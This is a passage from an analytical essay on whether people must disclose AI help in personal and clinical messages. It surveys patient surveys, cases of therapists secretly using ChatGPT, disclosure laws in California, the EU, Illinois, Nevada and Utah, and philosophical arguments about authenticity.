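The researchers considered three policies for hospitals: telling no patients about the AI, telling all of them, or letting each patient decide whether to be told. They thought the third was ethically reasonable but hard to run, and they recommend telling all patients in simple terms. They argue that patients have a right to know the source of information about their care, and that hiding the AI would worsen the existing imbalance of power between clinicians and patients. They add that the fall in satisfaction was too small to be an obstacle to disclosure.

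Only the last of these arguments depends on the survey. If the label had lowered ratings by a full point, patients would have had the same right to know, but hospitals would have had a stronger motive not to tell them. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom the researchers cite, raises a different objection. She argues that a bare notice will mean little to patients, while an explanation of the technical details and risks may overwhelm them.

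In a follow-up survey, 893 participants ranked five possible notices. A third ranked this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." It was the shortest, and Cavalier and colleagues took its popularity to mean that patients want brevity. Duke is adopting it. But the notice names the doctor as the writer and doesn't mention AI, so patients may have liked it because it sounds reassuring. If GPT-3.5 wrote the reply and the doctor changed two words, the notice is hardly accurate. The researchers didn't test how this notice affected satisfaction, since the label in the main survey named AI as the author.

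Clinicians in pilots seem to rely on AI drafts less than this suggests. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. The drafts didn't consistently save time, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

### Therapists who used ChatGPT without telling clients

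Unlike the Duke exchanges, therapists' messages are often mainly about comfort. MIT Technology Review has reported on several clients who discovered that their therapists were using AI. Al-Sibai's *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI* retells three of these cases.

Hope, a 25-year-old American, messaged her therapist after her dog died. The kind reply said how hard it must be "not having him by your side right now", but the therapist had forgotten to delete a line at the top about making the response "more human, heartfelt". Hope felt "kind of betrayed" and trusted her therapist less. She had started therapy because she had trouble trusting people. The therapist admitted using AI and explained that she had never had a dog herself. Her worry is understandable, but the AI lacked that experience too, and she could have told Hope that she was worried.

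Declan, a 31-year-old in Los Angeles, suggested turning off both cameras during a video session with a poor connection. His therapist accidentally shared his own screen, and Declan watched him type what Declan was saying into ChatGPT and pick from the answers. Declan began repeating the chatbot's suggestions before the therapist could offer them, and the therapist seemed to think they were making progress. When Declan confronted him at the next session, the therapist cried and said he had run out of ideas, but still charged for the session.

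The third client was Laurie Clarke, the journalist who wrote the article. Her therapist sent her an unusually long and polished email. At first its length heartened her because it suggested the therapist had taken time over each of her points. Then she noticed a different font and American-style dashes, which looked odd from a therapist in Britain. The therapist said she only dictated her longer emails to AI. That may well be true, but Clarke couldn't check it and still suspected that her own email had gone into ChatGPT.

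All three clients found the evidence by chance. Therapists who successfully hide their AI use don't appear in reports like this, and Clarke went looking for other cases on Reddit, so the stories can't show how common the practice is. The clients' objections differed somewhat. Declan's therapist had let AI do much of the thinking in a live session, while Clarke worried mainly about where her private email had gone.

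### What professional bodies advise

*APA Urges Caution About Incorporating AI Into Clinical Practice* describes the American Psychiatric Association's 2023 position, which treated openness about AI as part of a physician's general duty of honesty. That duty allows exceptions when full disclosure would harm the patient or someone else. An American Counseling Association task force advises clients in *Recommendations for Client Use and Caution of Artificial Intelligence* that their counsellor should explain the use of AI to them.

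The American Counseling Association was still revising its 2014 ethics code in January 2026, according to NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026). What appears to be a draft of the new code requires counsellors to tell clients if they use AI for records or documentation. It also lists "uses of artificial intelligence" among the matters to cover with clients when technology is involved. Neither passage specifically mentions AI-drafted messages.

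The Australian advice is stricter. The Australian Psychological Society's *Using AI in psychological practice* says a generic notice about AI is not enough and psychologists need explicit written consent for each tool and each use of data. A therapist following it would have needed Hope's consent before giving her message to ChatGPT. But a consent form, like a general notice in a platform's terms, wouldn't tell her whether AI had drafted a particular message.

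### California's exemption for reviewed messages

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about "patient clinical information". It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to National Law Review. Each message must include a disclaimer about the AI and clear instructions for contacting a human. In a phone call, the patient must hear the disclaimer at the start and at the end.

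Before passing the bill, legislators limited it to clinical information and exempted messages reviewed by a licensed person, according to the Medical Board of California (2024), which has jurisdiction over physicians who break the law. Under Section 1339.75 of the California Health and Safety Code, a message needs no disclaimer if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed it. The exemption sets no minimum for how long the review must take or how thorough it must be.

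The exemption makes sense as a safety measure. A nurse who reads a draft can catch a wrong dose, and a practice that wants to avoid disclaimers has a reason to keep a nurse reading. That may protect patients more than a label would. But the exemption doesn't help patients who want to know whether their doctor chose the words. In the Duke survey, physicians had checked every AI reply, so Cavalier and colleagues are recommending disclosure for the kind of message that California exempts.

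### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's rules cover far more than health care. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The main guide to it, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act places duties on providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and offer it under their own name, and on deployers, who use a system in a professional capacity. Article 2(10) exempts people using AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity", but not the company that provides the system. An online service that only carries other people's AI-written messages is not a deployer, although the Commission encourages such services to preserve any marks in the messages.

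Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI, unless it is obvious. The Commission doesn't count a conversation as direct if a person stands between the user and the AI, as when a customer service worker uses AI to word replies. It also warns companies not to avoid the duty just because a human could step in. A service that mixes AI-generated and human replies must disclose the AI-generated ones unless humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the main participants in the conversation.

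Providers must also mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it. The Commission exempts grammar fixes, light polishing and translation, but not rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. In an earlier example, a woman wrote a condolence note in Portuguese and had AI translate it into English. The provider would not have to mark that translation, but it would have to mark the note if she had asked the AI to write it from scratch.

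A recipient can't see the mark and would have to run the message through a detection tool, which providers must make available. The Act requires providers to give the information by the time of "first exposure", which the Commission interprets as the moment when someone decides to check. Recipients rarely suspect AI in a message from a friend, so few will check. Copying plain text into a messaging app also removes any mark stored in hidden file data, and a watermark built into the choice of words is hard to detect in four sentences.

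Deployers must visibly label text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group can read it. The Commission excludes private correspondence (even for professional purposes), small closed groups on messaging apps, and an organisation's internal communications.

Even published text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission defines review more strictly than California does. It requires a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check or cursory approval isn't enough, and any substantive change by AI after the review cancels the exemption.

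Vanderbilt's condolence email would probably have needed no label under these rules, because the college sent it to its own community. If the college had published it on a public website as information about a shooting, the exemption for human review would have been hard to claim, because a fact-check should have caught that the email said "shootings" when there had been only one.

Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026) confirms that generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. That deadline has passed, so all of Article 50 now applies.

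### Illinois and Nevada restrict AI in therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, limits how therapists may use AI. It allows them to use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and drafting messages about logistics, and for supplementary support, such as keeping notes. If a therapist records or transcribes a session for AI to process, the client must first receive a written explanation and give consent.

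Under the Act's definition of consent, the client must agree specifically and in writing, and can withdraw later. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other things doesn't count. This would rule out the kind of consent Morris described when he said everyone consents when they start using Koko.

Under Illinois law, supplementary support can't involve "therapeutic communication", which includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. A therapist who has AI draft a condolence message therefore seems to go beyond the permitted uses, and the definition doesn't depend on whether the therapist reads the draft first.

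The stricter reading follows the Act's text more closely, because the Act lets therapists use AI "only to the extent" that it fits the permitted uses. But a separate list in the Act forbids AI to "directly interact" with clients in therapeutic communication, and to generate treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval. A therapist could argue from this list that legislators wanted to stop AI from treating people unsupervised, and that an approved draft is neither direct nor unsupervised. The penalty can reach $10,000 per violation, which is a good reason for a therapist to write condolences without AI.

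The definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the limits on therapists' AI use don't apply to psychiatrists in the same way. Another clause, read literally, would then stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators almost certainly didn't intend.

Peer support is exempt from the whole Act. To qualify, the supporter must have lived experience of a mental health condition or of recovery from substance use, and must offer encouragement, understanding and guidance "without clinical intervention". An untrained volunteer can therefore send an AI-written message of sympathy without disclosing that AI wrote it, while a qualified therapist who does the same risks a fine. One defence of this difference is that clients rely on and pay for a therapist's professional judgment. But someone seeking support on a forum may be just as distressed, and is less likely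 to have a trained person watching for signs of danger.

Nevada also passed a law in 2025, which the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board summarises as forbidding AI systems to provide mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000. Human providers may use AI only for administrative tasks. They must independently review what it produces, whereas in California review is optional and lets them omit a disclaimer.

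### Utah's rules for mental health chatbots

The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025, requires disclosure from some chatbots. It covers a chatbot that holds conversations like those a client would have with a licensed therapist, if its supplier presents it as able to treat or help manage a mental health condition or a reasonable person would believe that it can.

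Such a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before someone first uses it, when that person returns after more than seven days away, and whenever the person asks. The supplier can't sell what people type and can share it only under narrow exceptions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

These rules are clear on direct questions about AI use, the hardest case for a peer supporter sending AI drafts. But they apply to the chatbot's supplier, not to a person who uses AI to write. The Utah Code also defines generative AI as producing its output "with limited or no human oversight", so a system falls outside the definition if a person carefully checks every message. Clinicians in Utah may have other duties. Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted at Mental Health Chatbots and Generative AI* notes that the state revised its disclosure rules for AI in consumer transactions and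 regulated services at the same time.

### Three senders under these rules

The law may allow a sender who approves an AI draft to send it without a label, require a label, or prohibit using AI at all, depending on who the sender is and where they are.

| Sender | California | EU | Illinois | Utah's chatbot rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician who approves a draft | No disclaimer, because of the review | No notice to the patient; the AI's provider marks the text | Probably illegal for a therapist, even with review | Don't apply |
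| Platform that offers drafts to volunteers | No duty, unless a health facility or clinic runs it | Must mark drafts from its own tool; no visible label if volunteers properly review them | Exempt as peer support | Apply only if a chatbot itself counsels people |
| Private person texting a friend | No duty | No duty; the AI's provider marks the text | No duty | Don't apply |

Suppose a therapist at a clinic asks an AI assistant to draft a reply to a client whose dog has died, then reads the draft and sends it. In California, the clinic needs no disclaimer because the therapist reviewed the message. It might not have needed one anyway, since a message about a dog may not count as clinical information. In the EU, the client is corresponding with the therapist and the message is private, so neither the rule on direct interaction nor the rule on published text applies. If the therapist let the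 assistant answer clients by itself, the assistant's provider would have to make sure the clients knew it was an AI.

In Illinois, the therapist has probably broken the law, no matter how carefully she read the draft. The Act also makes communications between therapists and clients confidential, so pasting the client's message into a public chatbot could breach confidentiality even if she then wrote the reply herself.

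California's law wouldn't cover a platform like Koko that added a drafting button for its volunteers unless a health facility, clinic or physician's office ran the service. If a hospital ran it and the messages concerned patients' clinical information, they would need a disclaimer even if the volunteers approved them, because the exemption requires review by someone with a licence or certificate.

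The EU's rules affect this platform more. If it offers the tool under its own name, it becomes a provider and must mark the drafts, even if it builds the tool on an open model, as LLUMI's researchers did. Whether support seekers must also receive a visible notice depends on how carefully volunteers review the drafts. A volunteer who reads the post and reworks the draft is clearly the one replying. If volunteers approve drafts after a one-second glance, a regulator could conclude that nobody has "properly reviewed" them and that the support seeker is really dealing with the AI. The platform would then have to tell support seekers so clearly, and the European Commission doesn't accept a notice that appears only in terms of use, which people often don't read.

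In Illinois, the peer support exemption protects the platform as long as the volunteers have the lived experience the definition requires. The platform would find it harder to claim the exemption if the system began sending replies by itself, because peer support has to come from "individuals". In Utah, the same change could make the tool a mental health chatbot if it held conversations like a therapist's. Because Utah's law refers to "limited" oversight, it is also unclear whether a volunteer's glance at a reply is enough, although a single reply sent by a volunteer is hardly a conversation with a chatbot.

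None of these laws requires the man texting his bereaved friend to disclose that AI drafted his message, whether he reads the draft carefully, skims it or sends it unread. Whether he should tell his friend anyway is a moral question. In the EU, the assistant's provider should have marked the draft as AI-generated, but the man can legally paste it into a messaging app that drops the mark.

His position changes only if he stops sending the messages himself. Suppose he sets up an AI agent to answer his texts while he travels, and it sends his friend condolences. The European Commission expects providers to design correspondence agents to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. His friend would then learn from the message that an AI had sent it on his behalf.

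## When a sender owes disclosure, tested on the cases

Comparing the man with Koko, Vanderbilt and Hope's therapist helps us decide whether he should tell his bereaved friend about the AI.

The last case in the table, like his, is invented. A woman with dyslexia writes half a page to a neighbour whose husband has died, mostly about the tomatoes he used to leave on her doorstep. An AI corrects her spelling and makes two confusing sentences clearer, and she posts the letter without mentioning the help.

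| Case | Relationship | What the AI did | What the recipient could expect | Who knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koko | Volunteers and anonymous strangers | Drafted | "Real people who truly get you" | Volunteers, and any recipients who saw and understood the notice | Higher ratings, faster replies, public anger; nobody reported measuring harm |
| Vanderbilt | College office and students | Drafted or reworded | No promise about authorship | Anyone who read the small print | Anger, and doubts about other official emails |
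| Hope's therapist | Therapist and client | Drafted or reworded | Professional care | The therapist, until Hope saw a leftover line | Hope trusted her less |
| Friend's condolence | Close friends | Drafted; the man replaced one sentence | No promise about authorship | The man | Probably comfort, unless the friend finds out |
| Sender with dyslexia | Neighbours | Revised | No promise about authorship | The sender | A letter she might otherwise not have sent |

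Recipients' reactions are a poor guide to who owed disclosure. Vanderbilt's office credited ChatGPT and got an angry response, while the man told nobody and his friend is probably grateful.

### Whether silence misleads

One argument for disclosure has three premises:

1. A friend who gets a personal message will believe that the sender found the words.
2. The sender knows that this belief is false and that the friend may care about it.
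3. Someone who knowingly causes a false belief that matters to another person should correct it.

The first premise is well supported. Zhu and Molnar found that people who know nothing about a message's origin judge the sender as if no AI were involved.

Philosophers usually reserve the word "lying" for saying something one believes to be false. A person can mislead without saying anything false. Kant's example is a man who packs a suitcase so that onlookers will conclude he is leaving on a journey. Kant didn't count this as a lie, because the man had declared nothing. The man with the bereaved friend is in a similar position if every sentence of his text is true, although he probably wants to comfort his friend rather than fool him.

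Philosophers disagree about whether misleading someone is less wrong than lying to them. Between friends the difference often seems small, since few people feel better on learning that a friend deceived them using only true sentences. But the distinction does give senders one firm rule, which is to remove any false statement from the draft, whatever they decide about disclosure. The man has to delete "I've been sitting here all evening trying to find the words" if his draft includes it, and a Koko volunteer has to delete a false claim of shared experience.

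The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because people often leave false beliefs uncorrected. A host doesn't usually owe an explanation to a guest who wrongly thinks the host baked the cake. People who defend not disclosing AI use think the same is true of borrowed words, and they cite greeting cards and speechwriters as examples.

### Greeting cards and ghostwriters

Radu (2026), in *When Is Emotion “Real”?*, notes that an AI-written condolence can seem cold, yet Americans buy billions of greeting cards, many with verses written by strangers. If a bought verse can express sympathy, it's fair to ask why a generated one can't.

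The answer may be that the recipient of a card knows where the verse came from. In an article carried by PsyPost, Givi, Kirk and Hass report five experiments in which people imagined using AI to write appreciation emails, birthday cards and love letters. Participants felt guiltier about this than about writing the messages themselves. But according to a reprint titled *Using AI for Heartfelt Messages Triggers Self-Guilt*, they felt no guilt about preprinted cards, because everyone understands that the sender only chose the card. Guilt in an imagined scenario doesn't prove that anyone did wrong, but we would expect this pattern if people object to hiding borrowed words rather than to borrowing them.

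In a case collected by Wang and Luppi, a woman discovered that her husband had used ChatGPT for "every card he's given me" and for months of apologies. She presumably knew he hadn't printed the cards himself, but she hadn't known about ChatGPT. The most popular comment on her post said the dishonesty would be the dealbreaker. The precedent of greeting cards therefore supports using borrowed words, but not hiding that they are borrowed.

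Ghostwriting is a closer comparison, because the words go out under someone else's name. An article from the Prindle Institute (2023) uses it to discuss the Vanderbilt email. Normally, a staff member drafts a letter based on similar ones, and others check and lightly edit it before the university sends it. ChatGPT also produces new text from patterns in old text, so the article argues that the lack of a human author isn't the main concern. This seems right for official letters. Few students imagine that a dean writes them personally, so ghostwriting doesn't mislead them much.

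People are less tolerant of secret ghostwriters in private life. In *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls in love with Christian partly through letters that Cyrano wrote for him, and audiences don't excuse the deception just because a human wrote the letters. Ghostwriting seems acceptable when the audience expects it and the person who signs takes responsibility for the text. Someone who sends a friend an AI-drafted text takes responsibility for it if they read it carefully, but for now the friend rarely expects AI to have drafted it.

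The best precedent for the man's silence is the help a friend or sister gives with a difficult letter. Recipients usually don't know about this help, and few people think the sender must confess to it. Battisti (2025), in *Second‑Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, accepts the comparison but thinks people have been too relaxed about friends supplying the words. He thinks a friend who supplies the wording of an apology to a partner raises the same moral problem as an AI that does so. He sees nothing wrong with a friend or an AI asking questions that help someone understand their own feelings.

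Battisti considers AI the more serious challenge because it is cheap, always available and unlikely to refuse. Asking a sister for help also uses up a favour, which shows that the letter matters to the sender. But someone who thinks the sister's help needs no disclosure should explain why a single AI-drafted text does, since ease and frequency are better reasons to worry about a habit than about one message.

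### What effort proves

Another argument for disclosure is that recipients treat effort as evidence of care, so a sender who hides AI help lets them overestimate how strong that evidence is. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) defines a mental proof as an observable action that someone takes to certify a fact about their own mind. Such actions matter because they are harder to fake than the words "I care about you", which anyone can write and which are therefore weak evidence from a person who might gain by faking them.

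Mental proofs can work through the effort they require. Suppose a close friend would spend up to 30 minutes on a condolence letter, while someone who feels little would spend at most 8. If a decent letter takes 20 minutes, only the close friend will write one. An AI that cuts the time to 10 minutes doesn't change this. But if an AI draft cuts it to one minute, both people will send a letter, and the recipient can't tell them apart. On this account, a tool that revises the sender's own text can preserve much of a letter's value as evidence, while one that drafts the whole letter may destroy it.

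They can also work through knowledge. Wojtowicz and DeDeo borrow the idea of a "proof of knowledge" from cryptography, where one party convinces another that they know something without having to reveal it. The method must work for people who have the knowledge and almost always fail for people who lack it. A condolence letter can be an informal proof of knowledge. The line about the tomatoes shows that the writer knew the dead man, because an AI couldn't have supplied it unless she had mentioned it. A graceful paragraph about how grief comes in waves may no longer suggest that the writer has thought about grief, because they could have prompted an AI to write it.

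One of the paper's examples is a crisis hotline volunteer. An encouraging reply normally shows a person in distress that someone valued them enough to listen. If the person suspects that the volunteer merely fed their message to a language model, Wojtowicz and DeDeo imagine them concluding "I am truly alone." The example is hypothetical, but a PeerPen user who moderates a mental health community feared much the same reaction.

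Defenders of silence reply that choosing, checking and sending a message takes care too. The man noticed that his friend needed to hear from him, described the loss, read the draft and rejected a phrase that didn't sound like him. That is a fair point about this man, but a less careful sender could send a similar message after barely glancing at the draft, and the friend couldn't tell the difference.

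A better reply starts from Battisti's observation that some people apologize well with little effort. A gifted writer who produces a beautiful condolence note in two minutes will also get credit for more effort than she made, but nobody thinks she must say how quickly she wrote it. So letting someone overestimate your effort isn't enough to create a duty to disclose.

The gifted writer differs from a careless user of AI in the attention she gives. She had to think about her friend for those two minutes, while a volunteer who pastes a post into an AI without reading it doesn't think about the post's author at all. The effort argument therefore applies strongly to that volunteer and only weakly to the man, who did think about his friend.

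Disclosure would also help people who write without AI. Suppose four in ten condolence texts are drafted by AI and nobody mentions it. If three of those four senders disclosed, the share of unlabelled texts drafted by AI would fall from four in ten to one in seven, and readers could trust unlabelled texts more. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think the damage to mental proofs is preventable if people can clearly tell which messages involved AI. This is a good reason to want a general custom of disclosure, but a weaker reason for any one friend of a grieving person to disclose, because a single text hardly changes the odds.

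Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that mental proofs matter most when people have no other way to establish trust, as in anonymous or infrequent exchanges online. Koko's recipients knew nothing about the volunteer except the reply, while the bereaved friend has years of other evidence about the man.

### The right to decide whose help to accept

People in distress have a legitimate interest in who helps them and who reads what they have written. They can act on that interest only if they know about the AI before the help arrives, so by this argument a note at the end of a finished reply isn't enough.

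This is a strong argument against what Koko did. Koko's introduction promised contact with real people, and support seekers couldn't refuse AI help in advance and still get a reply from a person. Kim and colleagues point out that in such arrangements the volunteer gets an easier task and more confidence, while the support seeker, who didn't choose the AI, may feel that they received less human attention.

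The usual reply is that this right binds services more than friends. Unlike a friend, a service describes what it offers, invites strangers to rely on it and sets the terms. I should be able to prepare what I say to you without your consent. It would be strange to need a bereaved person's permission before asking my sister how to word a text to them.

But one of PeerPen's users had the opposite preference, and would use the tool to answer an anonymous stranger but not someone they knew personally. The two views are compatible. A stranger on a support platform may have a stronger claim to know about the AI, because the platform made a promise, while a friend may have more right to expect a message the sender wrote.

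The reply also fails for private information, which even a friend should leave out of the prompt or ask permission to share. In a study that Wang and Luppi cite, an interviewee balked at pasting a partner's messages into an AI because "it's also their texts".

### When disclosure would take away the comfort

The main argument against disclosure is that it may hurt the person it is meant to protect. A condolence is meant to comfort, and the experiments show that an AI label usually makes words less comforting. A grieving person may gain nothing from knowing how a friend wrote a text, so on this view it is kinder not to tell them.

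One could reply that a benefit that depends on a false belief is a doubtful reason to preserve that belief. Someone could use the same argument to defend almost any comforting deception, and the sender, who decides whether to disclose, avoids embarrassment by staying silent.

This reply is persuasive for a sender who doesn't care about the recipient, but less so for the man. His friend believes, wrongly, that the man wrote every sentence. The friend also believes, correctly, that the man cares about him, and that belief probably provides most of the comfort. A bare "AI helped write this" corrects the first belief but may weaken the second. In the study by Khadpe and colleagues, a label like this stopped an apology from being evidence of warmth. So a true label can lead a grieving friend to underestimate how much the sender cares.

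A fuller explanation should do less damage, but it may not prevent it all. Wang and Luppi cite an experiment by Fan and colleagues on intimate messages, in which recipients sensed less effort and authenticity from the sender when AI was more involved. A brief disclosure from the sender only partly made up for this. In Wang and Luppi's own collection, bad reactions to disclosure far outnumbered good ones. But one woman, annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, said it led to "some tough conversations", and she decided that he cared.

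The timing of disclosure also matters. A note about ChatGPT at the bottom of a condolence text makes a friend who has just lost his mother think about the sender. The sender could instead tell him a few weeks later, when the friend mentions the text or they talk about how hard it was to know what to say. This avoids intruding right after the death, but it leaves the friend with a false belief for those weeks. Waiting is reasonable for a text but would be much harder to defend for wedding vows, because the recipient might want to know before accepting them.

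### Messages that a person should write themselves

Battisti doubts that honesty about using AI would solve the whole problem. In his main example, Jamie is arguing with a partner, Kia, by text. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviews the replies it generates and sends them. The replies match what Jamie intends, and the couple make up. Battisti thinks Kia could reasonably object even if Jamie had been open about ChatGPT from the start.

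To explain why, he distinguishes two kinds of obligation between partners. Some concern only the result. If I have promised to mow the lawn and I'm bad at it, I can pay a gardener to do it better. Others require me to act personally. If my partner's sister dies, I can't fulfil my duty to console her by paying a psychologist, even one who is better at it. Battisti puts seeking forgiveness in the second group.

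Fulfilling such a duty requires what he calls second-person authenticity, which has two conditions. The sender must go through the thinking and feeling that produce the act, and the act must fit the person the partner has come to know. Removing "deepest sympathies" made the man's text sound more like him, which helps with the second condition. It did little for the first, because the AI had still worked out most of what to say.

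Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, is more favourable to AI. He argues that someone who uses it reflectively, as a kind of co-author, may become more morally engaged with their partner. In his version of the story, Jamie keeps refining the prompt and edits the result, which could help Jamie find words that Jamie wouldn't have found alone. Lavazza also draws on Kant's view that an act has moral worth when a person does it from duty, so an apology could be admirable even if it doesn't come naturally.

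Battisti answers in *Co‑authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second‑Person Authenticity* (2025) that this Jamie is more involved, but that Kia still can't tell which parts of the apology are Jamie's. He would allow an AI to translate, correct typos or point out a sentence that Kia might misunderstand, because it is then acting as a proofreader. He also accepts that using ChatGPT as a co-author could express commitment if Jamie is open about it. Disclosure matters here because Kia could then postpone judgment and see whether Jamie learns to apologise better.

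Battisti's account explains why an honest sender can still disappoint someone. The newlywed's partner might have done so even if he had admitted using ChatGPT for his vows. But the comparison with the psychologist makes the man's text look worse than it is. Battisti concedes that Jamie's case isn't really like hiring a psychologist, and the same is true of the man, who will presumably go to the funeral and answer the phone afterwards. He owes his friend company and concern, but it's less clear that he owes him four original sentences. Battisti also says that partners' reasonable expectations of each other determine which tasks they must do personally, so two friends who both use AI for everything might owe each other less original wording.

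### Three positions on the duty to disclose

People who accept some of these arguments can still reach different conclusions about when a sender must disclose.

| Case | Always disclose | No duty if the sender means the words | The duty varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koko | Yes, for every reply | No, if the volunteer has read the post and every claim is true | Yes, clearly and in advance |
| Vanderbilt | Yes, and the office did | No, if the signatories checked the text and meant it | A weak duty; the office owed students a careful email first |
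| Friend's condolence | Yes | No | Usually not, unless the friend asks or comes to rely on the wording |
| Sender with dyslexia | Yes, even for corrections | No | No |

It's hard to find anyone who holds that senders should always disclose. Wojtowicz and DeDeo come close, because they want people to distinguish communication with AI from communication without it, but they are describing what would protect trust in general rather than setting a rule for every text. The Bullshit Machines, an online course about language models, is stricter in a different way, advising against using a model at all for a love note or a condolence. It also warns that passing off a model's words as your own makes an apology less sincere.

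A universal disclosure rule is easy to follow and leaves no room for excuses. It works well for Koko, where a clear notice would have told support seekers something they had good reason to want to know. But it would also make the woman with dyslexia tell her neighbour that software had fixed her spelling. Her neighbour might then wonder whether the detail about the tomatoes also came from the software, or ask why she needed it, which would force her to reveal a disability or avoid the question. A defender could exempt spelling and grammar, but the rule would then no longer be universal, and the defender would have to decide how much help requires disclosure.

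The Vanderbilt case shows another limit of the rule. The office disclosed that it had used AI, but its email to students still got the number of shootings wrong and didn't say where to find help.

Many people who use AI for personal messages think sincerity is enough. One user in Wang and Luppi's collection wrote, "It's still real if I mean what I'm saying." Lavazza's argument partly supports the idea that a person can take moral ownership of words an AI helped to write, although he defends a way of using AI rather than a right to conceal it.

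This view gives a sensible answer for the woman with dyslexia and a plausible one for the man. It does worse with Koko. A volunteer can sincerely mean "I'm so sorry you're going through this", but the service is still bound by its promise of real people. It's also doubtful that anyone can mean a paragraph they approved in a second. At Vanderbilt, Joseph stood by the message of inclusivity, but neither she nor her co-signatories can have meant that there had been several shootings.

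Senders can also misjudge their own sincerity. Wang and Luppi describe users who worked out what they felt by talking to ChatGPT, including one who couldn't tell anger from hurt until it asked a question. In another study they cite, people worried that an AI could convince them they felt more or less than they did. A sender may read an AI-written "I'm heartbroken for you", like how it sounds and decide that they feel that way.

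More of the researchers favour a duty that depends on the circumstances. Hancock and colleagues think some uses need no disclosure, and Kim and colleagues want communities to set rules that distinguish a full draft from one accepted phrase. Nakano and colleagues recommend that writing tools offer transparency suited to the context. Battisti also thinks the wrong comes in degrees and depends on the relationship, though disclosure isn't his main concern.

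This position fits the four cases best. At Koko, strangers in distress received full AI drafts from a service that had promised human contact, and they had no other evidence that the volunteer cared. Nearly every argument for disclosure applies there. Hope's therapist also owed her disclosure, because Hope was relying on the therapist's professional attention and had shared her grief in confidence.

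Students expect staff to draft official emails, so Vanderbilt's office had a weaker duty to mention ChatGPT, although some students would have wanted to know. Its duty to have someone think about the shooting and check the text was much stronger. The woman with dyslexia decided everything her letter says, so her neighbour has no important false belief to correct. If she had asked for a complete draft from the words "neighbour's husband died", her case would be much like the man's.

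The man probably has no duty to volunteer that he used AI, since he thought about his friend, corrected what sounded wrong and made no claim about how he wrote the text. But if his friend asks, he has to tell the truth. If the friend says he has kept the text because nobody else found such good words, the man should tell him, because the friend now values something the man didn't do.

The weakness of a duty that varies by case is that senders decide for themselves whether they owe disclosure, and Zhu and Molnar's results show how much a sender gains by staying quiet. A volunteer can always decide that an AI draft was only a starting point and doesn't need to be disclosed. Services can reduce the problem by setting rules in advance, but friends need some way to check themselves.

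### Newman's test

In the Associated Press article carried by ABC News, Sarah Newman's test is that people shouldn't use AI for their wedding vows if they wouldn't be comfortable telling their partner. She expects norms about AI to emerge and suggests using conflicted feelings as a guide until then.

This test helps a sender decide whether to use AI, but it doesn't settle whether to disclose it, since someone can be comfortable with the idea of telling their partner and never do so. It is still useful because it makes the sender think about the recipient before there is anything to hide. The husband who used ChatGPT for months of apologies might have stopped at the first one if he had imagined explaining it to his wife.

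The test can be too strict. The woman with dyslexia might dread telling her neighbour about the AI because people have mocked her spelling since school, and it would be a pity if that dread stopped her from sending the letter. Mentioning ChatGPT on the day of a funeral would make the man uncomfortable, but so would mentioning almost anything about himself.

The test can also be too lenient. Vanderbilt's office was comfortable enough to print the credit, so it passed the test and sent the email. A Koko volunteer might feel just as comfortable because the app offered the button. People who use AI constantly may stop feeling conflicted about it, and a sender who never thinks about the recipient will feel no discomfort.

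Senders may also misjudge the reaction. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found that people consider disclosure important but can still trust an author less for disclosing. A sender might feel comfortable disclosing because they expect their partner to appreciate the honesty, then find that their partner trusts them less.

A better version would consider the recipient's reasons instead of the sender's comfort. The sender could imagine the recipient reading the whole exchange with the assistant, including the prompt and every edit. The neighbour would find a badly spelled letter about her husband, then the same letter with the spelling fixed, and would have little to object to. A support seeker might find their own post, pasted in without comment, and a reply the volunteer sent unchanged. The man's friend would find two sentences about himself and the funeral, four from the AI, and one that the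 man had replaced because it didn't sound like him. Some friends would be touched by that and others would wish he had sent just the two sentences, so the man still has to know how his friend would feel.

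## What an AI assistant should do when asked to write the message

When the man asked for a condolence text, his assistant wrote one. It could have asked what he remembered about his friend's mother, offered to edit a draft he wrote himself, or suggested that he tell his friend about the AI. The developer's choice among these responses affects everyone who makes a similar request.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

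The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document of rules and worked examples that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users, or companies that build products on the models, can override.

"Do not lie" is a default under which the assistant shouldn't mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", including the friend who receives the text. But a user can override it with an explicit instruction. Read literally, the rule stops the assistant from inventing a fond memory of the friend's mother on its own initiative, but not at the man's request.

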